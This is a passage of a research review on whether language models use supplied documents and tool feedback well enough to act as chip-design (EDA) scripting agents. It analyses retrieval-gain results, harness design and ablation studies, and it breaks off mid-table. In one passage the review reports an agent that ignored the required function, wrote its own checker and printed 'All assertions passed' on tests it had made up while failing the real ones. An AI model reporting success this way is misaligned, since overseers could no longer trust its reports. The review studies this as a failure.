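# From question answering to engineering agents: reliable use of documents and tool feedback

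## The claim and the terms it uses

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to design and check computer chips. Research groups and companies now connect large language models to this software, some as assistants that answer questions about the manuals, others as agents that write scripts, run them and repair them when they fail. Some of these groups and companies hold that a model must reliably use retrieved documents and tool output before it can carry out long technical tasks on its own, and people who build agents for other technical work make similar arguments. The claim combines several propositions about engineering work, models and the software around models, and some are better supported than others.

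### One job, two kinds of system

*ZhuLong* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 158 jobs for PyAether, the Python interface to the commercial design program Empyrean Aether. One job is to write a script that deletes certain figures (drawn shapes such as rectangles) from a chip layout.

A question-answering system only has to give the engineer a written answer. It can draw on parametric knowledge, which is what a model has stored in its weights during training. There is little public text about interfaces like this one, so a builder would probably add retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document collection, here the manuals, and places the passages it finds in the model's input before the model answers. A good answer names two functions, `aeSelectFigs` to select the figures and `aeDeleteObj` to delete them. Anyone grading that answer against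 the manual would likely accept it.

An agent has to change the layout for the engineer. The agent that Liu and colleagues built had three tools: one to search for functions, one to fetch a function's documentation and one to run code in Aether. It searched for "delete figure objects", found the same two functions and wrote a script that passed an ordinary Python list to `aeSelectFigs`. That call succeeded, but the deletion then failed because it needs an internal selection kept by Aether's C++ core, which an ordinary list does not fill. The documentation does not mention this requirement, and the error message, "Failed to delete the selected figures", gave no cause. In five more executions, the agent changed only its own test code and kept using the ordinary list.

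Tool feedback is what a program returns after the agent uses it, such as an error log, a measurement or a test result. Read-back is the part of that feedback that reaches the model, which can be much less than the whole. *Run, Read Back, Refine* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from largely the same team, describes another design program, Cadence Virtuoso, that reports the file and line of an error only when someone switches on a debugging option. Even then, the agent's read-back does not include the trace. Grounding means basing an answer or an action on supplied documents or observed tool results rather than on parametric knowledge alone. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from first step to last, and Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a system solves in a single run.

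### Model plus harness

In *My AI Adoption Journey*, a programmer's account of learning to work with these systems, Hashimoto (2026) defines an agent as a language model that can chat and invoke external behavior in a loop. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) say an agent must perceive an environment, maintain state, reason and decide, act, and adapt to feedback. Their definition excludes a single call to a model, a fixed automation script, and a RAG system that searches once and answers once. The important part of an agent is the loop, in which the model acts, observes the result and chooses the next action.

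A model cannot run this loop alone, since all it does is take in data and put out text (or, in some models, other media). The harness is the software around the model that builds its input, runs its tools, stores state and checks results. Trivedy (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a blog post from the agent-software company LangChain, gives the popular formula, "Agent = Model + Harness". Guo and colleagues treat the agent as a pair and then split the harness into its parts:

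$$\text{agent} = \langle \mathcal{M}, \mathcal{H} \rangle, \qquad \mathcal{H} = \langle \text{observation}, \text{context}, \text{control}, \text{action}, \text{state}, \text{verification} \rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the model (or several models that share the work) and $\mathcal{H}$ is the harness, which has six runtime components. The layout job uses all six. The symbols in the table come from the survey.

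| Component | General task | In the layout job |
|---|---|---|
| Observation interface, $\mathcal{I}_{\text{obs}}$ | Turns raw signals into something the model can read | Passes on each script's status, output and error text |
| Context manager, $\mathcal{C}$ | Decides what enters the model's input, when and in what form | Puts the description of `aeSelectFigs` and the earlier errors into the input |
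| Control loop, $\mathcal{L}$ | Schedules steps, retries and stopping | Allows another attempt or ends the run |
| Action interface, $\mathcal{I}_{\text{act}}$ | Turns the model's output into executable operations | Sends the script to Aether |
| State and artifact store, $\mathcal{S}$ | Keeps history, plans, logs and files | Keeps earlier scripts and their results |
| Verification and governance layer, $\mathcal{V}$ | Checks, constrains and repairs what the agent does | Confines the script to a sandbox; could also check whether the figures are gone |

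The formula is a definition, and the angle brackets only list parts. The plus sign does not mean that the model and the harness make separate contributions to success that add up, because the same harness may help one model a lot and another hardly at all.

The model's weights do not change between steps, so anything it needs to know at step 40 about steps 1 to 39 must be in its input or somewhere a tool can fetch it from. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls this input the "context state" and includes in it system instructions, tools, external data and the message history. This report uses the term in nearly the same sense, to mean everything the model's input contains at a given step about the task, the documents, earlier actions and their results. Guo and colleagues express the idea as $C = A(c_1, c_2, \dots, c_n)$, where the $c_i$ are pieces such as retrieved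 passages, tool outputs and the current request, and $A$ is the procedure that selects, compresses and arranges them. (This $C$ is the finished input, whereas $\mathcal{C}$ above is the component that makes it.) An agent's context is therefore rebuilt at every step, and a fault can enter through any piece or through the assembly.

### Where the claim comes from

The wording comes from a paper on question answering, *ChipLingo*, by Li, Yu and colleagues (2026). They gave general models domain training, which is further training on the texts of one field, using more than 200,000 pages of documentation on over 50 EDA tools. They found that this training could make a model worse at using documents supplied with a question. They conclude that a stable capability for using external knowledge is "an important prerequisite for further constructing EDA agents and harness systems".

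The strength of the claim varies elsewhere in the paper. In the introduction, Li and colleagues write that retrieval use can be viewed as a "foundational ability" for higher-level systems. Later they write that the problem "directly determines" whether agents can make steady use of outside knowledge and tool feedback. The experiments include no agents. They use a benchmark of short-answer questions, which another language model grades as right or wrong. Li and colleagues therefore extend the claim from questions to agents by argument, based on the observation that agents also depend on documents, tool feedback and contextual state when they decide what to do.

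Others make similar claims, though mostly with more emphasis on the context than on the model's ability to use it. The blog post *The New Skill in AI is Not Prompting, It's Context Engineering* says that most agent failures are now failures of context, not of the model. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of memory, skills and protocols for agents, write that many of the largest gains in reliability came from changing the environment around a model rather than the model itself. Vishnyakova (2026), in *Context Engineering*, goes further, claiming that "whoever controls the agent's context controls its behavior". Park (2026), in *Agentic Problem Frames*, attributes reliability to the engineering structures around the model as well as to its reasoning, and offers two worked scenarios, business travel and the supervision of industrial equipment, which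 Park calls a conceptual proof.

Most of this is opinion from practice or synthesis of other people's work, but *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (Bousetouane, 2026) reports an experiment. It kept the model fixed and gave agents in regulated fields a poor, structured or hardened context. Scores for the quality of the context predicted the matching behavior. For instance, better grounding went with fewer unsupported statements. This is decent evidence that context matters, but it cannot show that context matters more than the model, because the model never varied.

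### The argument in four premises

Nobody in this literature sets the argument out formally, but it seems to need these four steps:

1. The facts an engineering task needs lie in documents and in the present state of the tools.
2. A model does not automatically use such facts when its input contains them.
3. A fact that the model misreads stays in the context state and spoils later steps.
4. The harness cannot fully make up for a model that misreads.

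The first reason to keep the facts outside the model is that EDA work depends on manuals. Li and colleagues call the field "document-driven" because each tool has its own commands and settings, which engineers must keep looking up. Training a model on many tools at once also introduced a new kind of error, in which it answered a question about one tool with commands from another. The second reason is that the state of the design changes. In *Run, Read Back, Refine*, Liu and colleagues distinguish three things a model can learn in advance (whether a string is well formed, whether an event is possible, and whether it happened) from a fourth that it cannot, which is what is true right now in a particular environment. A well-formed script that calls documented functions can still change the wrong cell of a chip, because the right cell depends on what is open and selected at that moment. Another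 PyAether job also depended on this kind of fact. The agent drew a rectangle with `aeCreateRect`, a real function that works only inside an open graphical session, but the script needed `dbCrtRect`, which acts on the design directly.

This premise is stronger for the current state of a tool than for its manual, because no training can store which cell an engineer has selected this afternoon. A model's weights could hold the contents of a manual, and domain training is an attempt to put them there. How much a model needs the documents therefore depends on how obscure the tool is and how often its commands change.

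That a model may leave a supplied fact unused is the premise closest to what Li and colleagues measured. In some cases the search returned a document with the right answer and the model answered from parametric knowledge anyway, a tendency they call parametric bias. Their measure is the retrieval gain, a model's accuracy with the correct document supplied minus its accuracy with no document:

$$\text{retrieval gain} = \text{accuracy}(\text{question} + \text{correct document}) - \text{accuracy}(\text{question alone})$$

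The gain fell below zero after domain training. Length is another possible cause. Long runs produce long inputs, and Anthropic's guide describes "context rot", a decline in a model's ability to recall information accurately as its input grows.

The premise concerns a model that received the right information and did not use it. Bousetouane points out that retrieved passages can be stale, irrelevant, incomplete or hostile, but those are faults in what the model received. The failed deletion doesn't fit the premise well either, because although the agent seemed to ignore its feedback five times, nothing in the error message pointed to the list. A different job from the same test is a clearer example. Its instructions, which were in the agent's input from the start, required a particular library function for checking a list of design views. The agent wrote its own checker instead. Its code printed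 "All assertions passed" on tests the agent had made up, but it failed the real tests.

An agent continues working from its mistakes, whereas a question-answering system stops once it has answered. Park describes agents that treat a successful call as a successful outcome ("execution equals success") and then base their plans on a state that does not exist. Vishnyakova gives the example of an agent that carries a long response from a banking system into every later step, whether or not it is relevant. Bousetouane adds that when several agents share a job, one that retrieves bad evidence passes it to the one that drafts, and a summary may drop an important warning. In the layout job, the selection call returned no error, and none of the later attempts revisited it.

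If the premise is right and mistakes linger, the hazard (the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far) should rise once the context state contains a mistake. But the loop that carries errors forward also gives the agent chances to catch them. Hashimoto reports from his own work that an agent that can check what it has done usually fixes its own mistakes. The premise therefore holds only when the feedback doesn't expose the error or the model fails to act on it.

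The last premise is the most contestable, because a harness can shorten the input, run tests automatically, reject a dangerous command and roll back a bad change. The reason to think this is not enough is that most corrections reach the model as more text, which it can also misread. A harness can block a wrong deletion without the model's help, but that does not identify what should be deleted instead. Liu and colleagues found in the ZhuLong experiments that the choice of model "remains a decisive factor" even with every tool and document in place. *Beyond the Model* (2026), a comparison of harnesses for software engineering, suggests that very weak models may be unable to make use of an elaborate harness. Neither finding isolates the effect of misreading, since a stronger model also plans better and writes better code.

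The writers who put context first disagree with Li and colleagues on this point. A team with a failing agent should improve its search, error messages and checks if reliability comes mostly from what the harness supplies, but should train the model or buy a better one if reliability comes from the model's ability to use what it gets.

### Three readings of "precondition"

"Prerequisite" and "precondition" can each mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence at all for another.

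On the strict reading, no agent succeeds without reliable use of documents and tool feedback, so a single clear counterexample would refute the claim. The model in *Run, Read Back, Refine* comes close to being one for short tasks, since it completed a minority of its scripting tasks with no documents or tools. But that experiment took away the documents and tools without changing the model's ability to use them. A proper counterexample would be a model that finished a long task despite a demonstrated habit of ignoring or misreading the documents and tool feedback it was given.

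On the more modest, graded reading, success falls as the agent gets worse at using documents and feedback. Researchers usually test this with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and measures the loss in performance, for example in Pass@1. An ablation of the search tool shows that the documents help the agent. To show that reliable use helps, an experimenter has to keep the documents and feedback the same and vary how well the model uses them, which is much harder.

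On the predictive reading, a builder can use a model's score on questions about documents to predict how well it will do as an agent. This could be false even if the graded reading is true. The models being compared might all read well enough that their differences as agents come from planning or coding, or answering from a manual and diagnosing from an error log might be different skills. The predictive reading could also be true simply because generally stronger models do better at both. That correlation would help someone choose a model, but it would not show that training on document questions makes a better agent.

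The phrase "important prerequisite" best fits the graded reading. Li and colleagues' plan to move from question answering and retrieval to fuller agent systems also relies on the predictive reading, because the progress they have measured so far is in question answering.

None of the three makes reliable use sufficient. Guo and colleagues call the model necessary but not sufficient, because it does not determine what it can observe, which actions are open to it or how anyone recovers from a failure. The same is true of reliable use. An agent that read "Failed to delete the selected figures" correctly would still not know what was wrong with the list. So agents that fail despite having good documents do not refute the claim, and improvement with better documents is not enough to establish its strict version.

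### The rival view

The opposing view is that stronger models will need less outside support. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), a study of agents that do machine-learning engineering, sums this up as "Post-training ate the harness." Developers increasingly carry out post-training, the later stages of a model's training, in a loop of real tool use, with rewards for planning, executing and debugging over many turns. The paper's hypothesis is that this training replaces the harness rules for search, recovery and stopping that engineers used to build around the model. It compares this to the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods which grow with computing power tend to overtake hand-built domain structure.

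People who build harnesses concede part of the point. Trivedy expects models to absorb some of what the harness does today, and Anthropic reports that smarter models already need less prescriptive engineering. *Beyond the Model* found that elaborate harnesses added less for stronger models.

The rival view most strongly challenges the premise that agents need manuals, since a model that learned an interface in training has less to look up, and the premise that builders must supply special machinery for reading and checking. It is a much weaker challenge to the premise that an agent must use its tool feedback well. A model trained by running code and reading the errors has practiced this. If that model then works with a plain harness, reliable use of feedback is still necessary, but the ability is now in the model. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) makes a similar distinction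 between the parts of a harness. Parts that compensate for a model's weaknesses, such as retrieval tricks and detailed step-by-step instructions, tend to become unnecessary as models improve. Parts that manage context do not obviously depend on the model's strength, and a task longer than the model's context window will always need some of them.

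## Question-answering tests of whether models use the documents they are given

Researchers can test whether a model uses a document by asking it the same question with and without the document in its input. The model and the question stay the same, so a consistent change in accuracy must come from the added text. Many also try an irrelevant document to see how unhelpful text affects the answers. Some add an incomplete document, which contains only part of the answer, so the model must supply the rest from its parametric knowledge.

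Besides the retrieval gain, which compares the correct document with no document, Li and colleagues measure the noise impact, which does the same for an irrelevant document:

$$\text{noise impact} = \text{accuracy}(\text{question} + \text{irrelevant document}) - \text{accuracy}(\text{question alone})$$

A noise impact near zero means that irrelevant text does little harm. Subtracting the noise impact from the retrieval gain cancels the no-document score and leaves accuracy with correct documents minus accuracy with irrelevant ones. This difference is a better guide to whether the model uses the documents' content, because the model is given extra text in both conditions.

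### Training an EDA model in three stages

Li and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, a general open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. In the first stage, domain training, the model learned to predict the next word in EDA manuals, papers, example scripts and question-answer pairs, many of which the team had generated from the documents. The team froze the model's bottom layers to protect its general abilities. The second stage, instruction tuning, used about 40,000 questions and answers from engineers' own records, which a stronger model had rewritten more cleanly.

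Neither of these stages trained the model to answer a question from supplied passages. That came in the third stage, retrieval training, for which the team made three examples out of each question-answer pair:

- The question with the three passages that a search ranked highest, so that the model learns to use them.
- The question with irrelevant passages, so that it learns to disregard them.
- The question with half of the relevant passages, so that it learns to combine them with parametric knowledge.

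The target answer is the same in all three. The published procedure does not check that the top three passages contain the answer, and no example trains the model to say that it lacks the information. The second omission matters more for an agent than for a question-answering system, because an agent that recognizes that information is missing can search again.

The team tested the results on EDA-Bench, an internal benchmark of several thousand short-answer questions about commands, design flows and common faults. The questions cover tools for logic synthesis, physical implementation, simulation and design-for-test (adding circuitry that makes a finished chip testable). Li and colleagues do not name the language model that graded the answers. They checked some of its grades by hand and report "high consistency", but give no figure. They plan to publish the benchmark, but nobody else can repeat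 the measurement until they do.

The table gives their results. The last column follows from the others by subtraction.

| Version of the model | No documents | Correct documents | Irrelevant documents | Retrieval gain | Noise impact | Correct minus irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24.5% | 31.8% | 23.1% | +7.3 | −1.4 | +8.7 |
| After domain training | 48.2% | 42.7% | 43.0% | −5.5 | −5.2 | −0.3 |
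| After instruction tuning | 52.1% | 48.3% | 47.5% | −3.8 | −4.6 | +0.8 |
| After retrieval training | 59.7% | 64.8% | 57.4% | +5.1 | −2.3 | +7.4 |

Domain training nearly doubled the number of questions the model could answer without retrieved documents. Retrieval had raised the model's score by 7.3 points before domain training, but lowered it by 5.5 points afterward. Instruction tuning recovered little of the lost benefit. After retrieval training, retrieved documents raised the score again, by 5.1 points.

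With correct documents, the domain-trained model scored 42.7% and the original model 31.8%, so a negative gain does not mean that domain training produced a worse assistant. An engineer who had to use the model at that stage would have done best to switch the search off.

These figures all come from the 8-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter version, which scored 70.0% on EDA-Bench, close to the commercial models GPT-5.4 (72.4%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (71.1%). Li and colleagues do not report the larger model's retrieval gain at any stage, so it is unclear whether it also stopped benefiting from the documents it was given.

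### Ignoring documents or being disturbed by them

The domain-trained model scored 48.2% without documents, 42.7% with correct documents and 43.0% with irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to parametric bias, meaning that the trained model ignores the documents and answers from its weights. But a model that completely ignored its documents would have stayed at 48.2%. The loss looks more like disturbance, in which any extra text prevents the model from giving some answers it otherwise could, lowering its score by about five points.

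The explanation is still partly right. The original model scored 8.7 points higher with correct documents than with irrelevant ones. For the domain-trained model the gap was 0.3 points, which is well within chance on a few thousand questions. On average, the domain-trained model seems to have stopped benefiting from the documents' content while still doing worse when given them. The two averages could also be this close if correct documents fixed some answers and spoiled as many others. Only results for individual questions would show this, and the paper doesn't report them.

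This kind of disturbance also occurs in models without domain training. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) asked small models general-knowledge questions without passages, sorted the questions into known and unknown for each model, and then asked them again with passages. When the passage contained the answer, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered only 58% of its known questions and 15% of its unknown ones. With ordinary search results, it correctly answered 49% of the known questions. Telling a smaller model that it could fall back on its own knowledge made almost no difference.

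These numbers probably exaggerate the problem. Pandey counted a passage as correct if it contained the answer string, which doesn't guarantee that it answered the question. Pandey also graded answers by exact match, and looser grading would have raised the 15% to about 21%. Some "known" answers may also have been lucky guesses the first time.

The split into known and unknown questions is useful for reading the EDA-Bench table, because it shows that retrieval gain depends on more than reading ability. Let $p$ be the share of questions a model answers correctly without documents, $r$ the rate at which correct documents turn a wrong answer into a right one, and $d$ the rate at which they turn a right answer into a wrong one. Then

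$$\text{retrieval gain} = (1-p)\,r - p\,d$$

Domain training raised $p$ from 0.245 to 0.482, which left fewer wrong answers for the documents to correct and more right answers for them to spoil. The gain from documents would therefore have fallen even if the model had used them exactly as before. Fixed rates of $r = 0.205$ and $d = 0.335$ reproduce both the +7.3 and the −5.5, so the drop can be explained without assuming that domain training made the model worse at reading documents.

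The rise in $p$ likely explains only part of the fall. The same calculation gives a spoiling rate of about 0.135 for irrelevant documents. For the rise in $p$ to explain the whole fall, documents that contain the answer would have to spoil more than twice as many good answers as irrelevant ones, but Pandey found that they spoiled somewhat fewer. The same rates predict a gain of about −12 points for the final model, but its actual gain was +5.1, so retrieval training seems to have changed how the model uses documents.

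*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) suggests a possible explanation for the domain-trained model's lower scores. Its experiments show that after a model learns a fact through fine-tuning, a change in context can enable or prevent recall of that fact. The EDA model learned its facts without retrieved passages, so adding any passage, correct or not, changes the context. If this change interfered with recall, it would lower both scores by about the same amount, as happened. However, the experiments used controlled facts instead of natural text such as manuals, so applying their results to EDA is a guess.

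Another possibility is that domain training weakened a skill that the original model had gained in post-training. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning consistently harmed instruction following, mathematics and code, the abilities that post-training had improved most. The ability to answer from a supplied passage could be harmed in the same way. However, the EDA model's score on a standard test of instruction following fell only from 87.6 to 85.8. The lower score appears to be the finished model's, so the later stages may have repaired earlier damage.

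### Whether fine-tuning usually weakens the use of supplied text

Other studies suggest that the effect depends on what the training examples reward. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that very few examples in three instruction datasets depended on text supplied by the user. Marking those examples during training improved the models' performance on tasks that depend on such text. Questions whose answers a model already knows reward it for answering correctly without reading. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes a finding by Goyal and colleagues that training on such questions makes a model rely more on knowledge stored in its parameters.

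The experiment by Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) in *Information Abundance Paradox* is the most relevant because it varied only the documents in the training examples and used the same family of models as the EDA work. They fine-tuned five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each question came with eight documents, of which none, four or all eight were from the question's field. Models trained with more relevant documents did better at test time when their documents supported the right answer, but worse when they had no documents or when the documents supported a wrong answer. Uzunoglu et al. call this "context addiction".

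They also give a mathematical reason why this trade is possible. Let $\mathcal{I}_k(\rho)$ be the least information about a task that a model's weights must hold for its expected error to stay at or below $\rho$, when its input has length $k$. For any longer input $m$,

$$\mathcal{I}_m(\rho) \leq \mathcal{I}_k(\rho)$$

because a model with the longer input can always discard the extra part and act like the model with the shorter one. The result says only that the weights can hold less when more is in the input. Whether training actually leads there is an empirical matter, and in a set of synthetic tasks it depended on the task. As the number of worked examples in the input grew, models relied on them more and more for simple operations on bits and strings, but not for arithmetic with remainders.

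This helps explain both the loss in Li and colleagues' model and the recovery. The first two training stages supplied no passages and rewarded answering from the weights, while the third supplied passages and rewarded reading them. Uzunoglu and colleagues' work suggests that the third stage should have lowered the EDA model's score without documents, but that score rose from 52.1% to 59.7%. The irrelevant passages in a third of the examples may have kept the model from relying on whatever it received. The third stage also gave the model more practice on EDA questions, and the experiment had no control group that got the same practice without passages.

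Fine-tuning can also make models use documents more reliably. In *ParamMute*'s comparisons (2025), several fine-tuning methods made models more faithful to the supplied text. Methods that changed only the prompt or how the model selects words reduced reliance on memory but also led to somewhat fewer correct answers. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* uses training passages that contradict the model's stored knowledge, so the model can only give the expected answer by using the passage. An engineering team might hesitate to copy this method, because a model that follows every passage will also follow false or outdated ones.

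Specialization can damage tool use even more severely. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) examines Goedel-Prover-V2, a model trained to write proofs for the proof checker Lean. After training on 1.8 million formal-mathematics examples and a round of reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy on a general test of calling tools had fallen from 89.4% to nearly zero. Training on 100 records of an agent working in Lean then produced broad gains in general tool use. One hundred examples seem too few to teach the skill from nothing, so specialization had probably suppressed it. The partial recovery of retrieval gain in EDA fits the same pattern and suggests that builders can repair the damage with fairly little training if they test for it.

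### Failures of search and failures of reading

A test that gives the model the correct document measures only how well the model reads it. A working system must first find the document, which can be harder than reading it when the sources are engineering manuals. *From Chunks to Functional Evidence* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the command `define_pdn_grid` in OpenROAD, an open-source chip design tool. The command's syntax, one of its default values and the limits on its use appear in separate parts of the documentation. An ordinary search splits manuals into short passages and ranks each by its similarity to the question, so it may return one of these parts and miss the others.

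Their remedy groups passages that describe the same function and searches the groups alongside the single passages. They tested it against the ordinary search on 100 questions over 33 OpenROAD documents, with Qwen2.5-72B writing the answers in both cases. ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for overlap in wording with a reference answer, rose from 0.345 with the ordinary search to 0.473. The model also received less text, an average of 1,415 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 1,697. With the ordinary search and DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, the score was 0.327.

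Better search very likely helped, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The ROUGE-L gain is weaker evidence that search was the bottleneck than it looks, because ROUGE-L rewards similar phrasing as well as correct content. DeepSeek-R1 did better than Qwen on BLEU, another measure of overlap. When Qiu and colleagues had a language model grade the answers for quality, the improvement was smaller (88.3 to 93.6 out of 100), and the grader was the same Qwen model that wrote the answers. Each figure comes from a single evaluation.

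Domain training can harm search as well as reading. The software that ranks passages usually relies on its own small model, an encoder, which turns text into numbers that can be compared. *FormBench* (2026), a test of search in patents for chemical formulations, reports experiments in which encoders were trained further on patent text before learning to match questions with passages. Training on about 50 million tokens made little difference or did slight harm, but training on about 800 million cut one encoder's ranking score from 0.147 to 0.008. A builder who sees a domain-trained system give worse answers with documents should therefore check which model the training changed.

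In other cases, the search finds the right text but the model misreads it. *FAB-Bench* (Qian, Yi and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 questions about semiconductor manufacturing, based on papers, patents and industry standards. One question asked for the voltage range in a pulsed process for etching away ruthenium, a metal used in chip wiring. All three models discussed here received text that listed 600 to 1,200 volts for the pulsed process and 60 to 100 volts for a continuous one. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered correctly. Qwen-Plus answered 50 to 150 volts, apparently from the wrong process, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 10 to 50 volts, which matches neither process.

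The same benchmark uses GPT-4.1-mini to score each answer on six qualities, including factuality and use of the context. In the etching case, Gemini got 0.90 for using its context and 0.17 for factuality, which suggests that it misread the context. Across all models and settings, however, the six scores rise and fall together, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.99. Qian and colleagues concede that this limits how well the scores can rank models, but argue that the pattern of scores in a particular case is still informative. The pattern is informative for the etching question, but the scores cannot reliably separate a system's search failures from its reading failures.

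The main experiment varied how much text the models could take in. Gemini's average score rose from 0.474 with a limit of 4,000 tokens to 0.876 with 28,000, then fell to 0.836 with 32,000. Qwen-Plus also peaked at 28,000, while DeepSeek-V3.2 kept improving. Part of the early rise may be due to longer answers rather than more document text, because the answer limit also grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens over the first few steps. The answer limit was constant during the late decline, which is therefore better evidence that more context can hurt some models. However, the decline is small, and newer models may not show it.

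Sometimes an assistant fails because the collection doesn't contain the answer, not because of poor search or reading. Wang, Harjono and Lawrence (*Towards Reliable Agents*, 2025) ran a document-based assistant for a university computing course over two years. In the second year it handled 451 questions, and teaching assistants judged that 86% of them needed material the collection lacked. They rated 67% of the valid questions as helpfully answered and 6% of the answers as harmful or wrong. A gap in the manual also partly caused the failed deletion in the ZhuLong test.

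An agent can recover from a failed search more easily than from a misreading. If a search returns nothing useful, the agent can try other words, but it has no particular reason to reread a voltage it has misread. One-shot question-answering tests allow only one search, so they probably overstate how much poor search would hurt an agent. They also don't measure how often an agent would catch its own misreading.

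### Whether question-answering scores predict agent success

Li and colleagues did not test an agent, so their experiments cannot show whether losing retrieval gain would hurt one or whether retrieval training would help. No published study appears to have measured both retrieval gain and success at long engineering tasks on the same models. The closest evidence concerns other kinds of questions or work.

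Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGCap-Bench*, come closest. They wrote 255 multiple-choice questions about the intermediate steps of a web-research agent, such as picking out relevant pages, spotting unsupported statements and admitting that the search results contain no answer. They then ran some of the same models as agents that searched the web to answer difficult questions. Larger Qwen3 models did better on both tests. To separate this from the effect of size, the team compared four Qwen models of about 30 billion parameters:

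| Model | Multiple-choice score (exact match) | Accuracy as a web-research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 10.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 35.4% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.0% | 18.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 49.2% | 20.0% |

The four models rank in the same order in both columns, but four is a very small sample, and the weakest is a base model, which without post-training would struggle with almost any instruction. The other three agents' scores lie within six points of one another on 200 questions. Lin and colleagues also took their multiple-choice questions from records of similar agents working on similar problems, which makes agreement between the columns more likely. Scores for planning and for reasoning from evidence tracked agent success more closely than scores for picking out relevant pages. If that holds elsewhere, a model's ability to find the right passage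 in a document predicts agent performance less well than its ability to reason correctly from that passage.

Studies differ on how well general question-answering scores predict success as an agent. In *APTBench* (2025), Qin, Xi and colleagues compared scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, with success on SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real software. Six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 had SWE-bench Verified scores that spanned 30 points. *Herding CATs* (2026), however, reports a correlation of about 0.8 between MMLU and success on its own set of agent tasks. The results probably differ because *Herding CATs* included small models that did poorly on everything, and a general test easily separates those from strong ones. Such a test is much less useful for choosing among strong models, which is the choice most builders face. Even in *Herding CATs*, models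 with 4 billion parameters and training in tool use outscored some 27-billion-parameter models without that training.

Questions drawn from agent work predict agent success better. Qin and colleagues turned successful agent runs into questions, for example by showing a model the first steps of a repair and asking for the next one, or by asking for the best solution to an installation error. Scores on these questions correlated strongly with SWE-bench Verified. In *AgentVQA* (2026), a set of questions about images for agents, the spatial planning questions ranked 12 models in nearly the same order as an interactive test of physical tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.895. So a static question can predict agent success, provided it resembles a decision the agent will have to make. EDA-Bench's questions about commands and common faults resemble some of those decisions, but they don't include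 the log of a half-finished job.

Models can also rank differently when they fetch a document with a tool instead of receiving it in the input. *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026) altered facts in patients' charts and scored whether six models' answers changed to match. In one condition the chart was in the input, and in the other the model fetched it section by section with a tool. With the tool, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from fourth place to first. GPT-5.4 fetched the same sections as the others but stayed at 0.050, while the best score was only 0.273. Reading a document all at once and reading it through a tool seem to be partly different skills, at least in this setting.

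Some newer benchmarks combine search and action in one task. In *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), agents serve bank customers by searching about 700 linked documents and then changing accounts with tools. The agents had trouble both finding the right documents and reasoning about the bank's policies. This task is much closer to engineering work than a short-answer test is, but readers cannot tell from an overall success rate whether the models with the highest retrieval gain made the best agents.

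Li and colleagues could run a more direct test by putting the four existing versions of their 8-billion-parameter model in one harness, with the same documents and the same EDA jobs. If reliable document use matters as much as they say, the version with retrieval training should beat the version before it by more than its extra knowledge can explain. Separating the effect of document use from the effect of extra knowledge would require one more version, trained on the same additional questions without any passages.

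## Experiments that take documents or tool feedback away from an agent

In *Run, Read Back, Refine*, the most informative ablation study in chip design, Liu and colleagues took away an agent's documents, its ability to run code, or part of what the code returned. They used EDA-Scripting-Bench, a set of 449 scripting tasks for four commercial programs:

- 158 tasks in Python for Empyrean Aether, through the PyAether interface.
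- 157 tasks in SKILL, a language based on Lisp, for Cadence Virtuoso. These have the same specifications as the PyAether tasks.
- 77 tasks in Tcl, a general scripting language, for Synopsys Custom WaveView, which measures waveforms.
- 57 tasks in Tcl for Cadence Innovus, which places and connects the parts of a digital chip.

An agent passes a task only if its script runs without errors in the real program and the resulting design passes every check. This is a better measure than EDA-Bench's, where a language model graded written answers. But a design can pass these checks and still break manufacturing rules. The tasks come from vendor documentation that the team cannot redistribute, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the experiment.

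The main model was DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It had one attempt of up to 2,500 seconds at each task, and the team ran each version of the agent on the whole benchmark five times.

### One cycle of work

The agent has the same three tools as the ZhuLong agent, plus a separate keyword search. Its code runs in an isolated session of the design program, which returns the status, error log, printed output and return value.

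A successful cycle on the rectangle job from the ZhuLong test would go roughly like this. The agent searches for a way to draw a rectangle and finds `aeCreateRect` and `dbCrtRect`. It fetches the documentation for one of them, which gives the parameters, return value and examples, then writes and runs a script. A script that uses `aeCreateRect` should fail because the isolated session is not graphical. If the error is clear enough, the agent switches to `dbCrtRect` and runs the new script. It stops when it judges that the job is done or that more attempts are unlikely to help. The agent chooses the order of these steps and can skip the search if it already knows the function.

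The documentation also includes notes from an earlier stage called self-exploration. Before the benchmark, an agent read the manuals, looked for gaps such as an unstated limit on a parameter, wrote small scripts to probe them and recorded the results. Because these notes are based on past tool feedback, the experiment does not fully separate documents from feedback.

### Facts that only the live program can supply

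To explain why execution should matter, Liu and colleagues sort information into four levels:

| Level | Question | In a layout script | Can a model learn it in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
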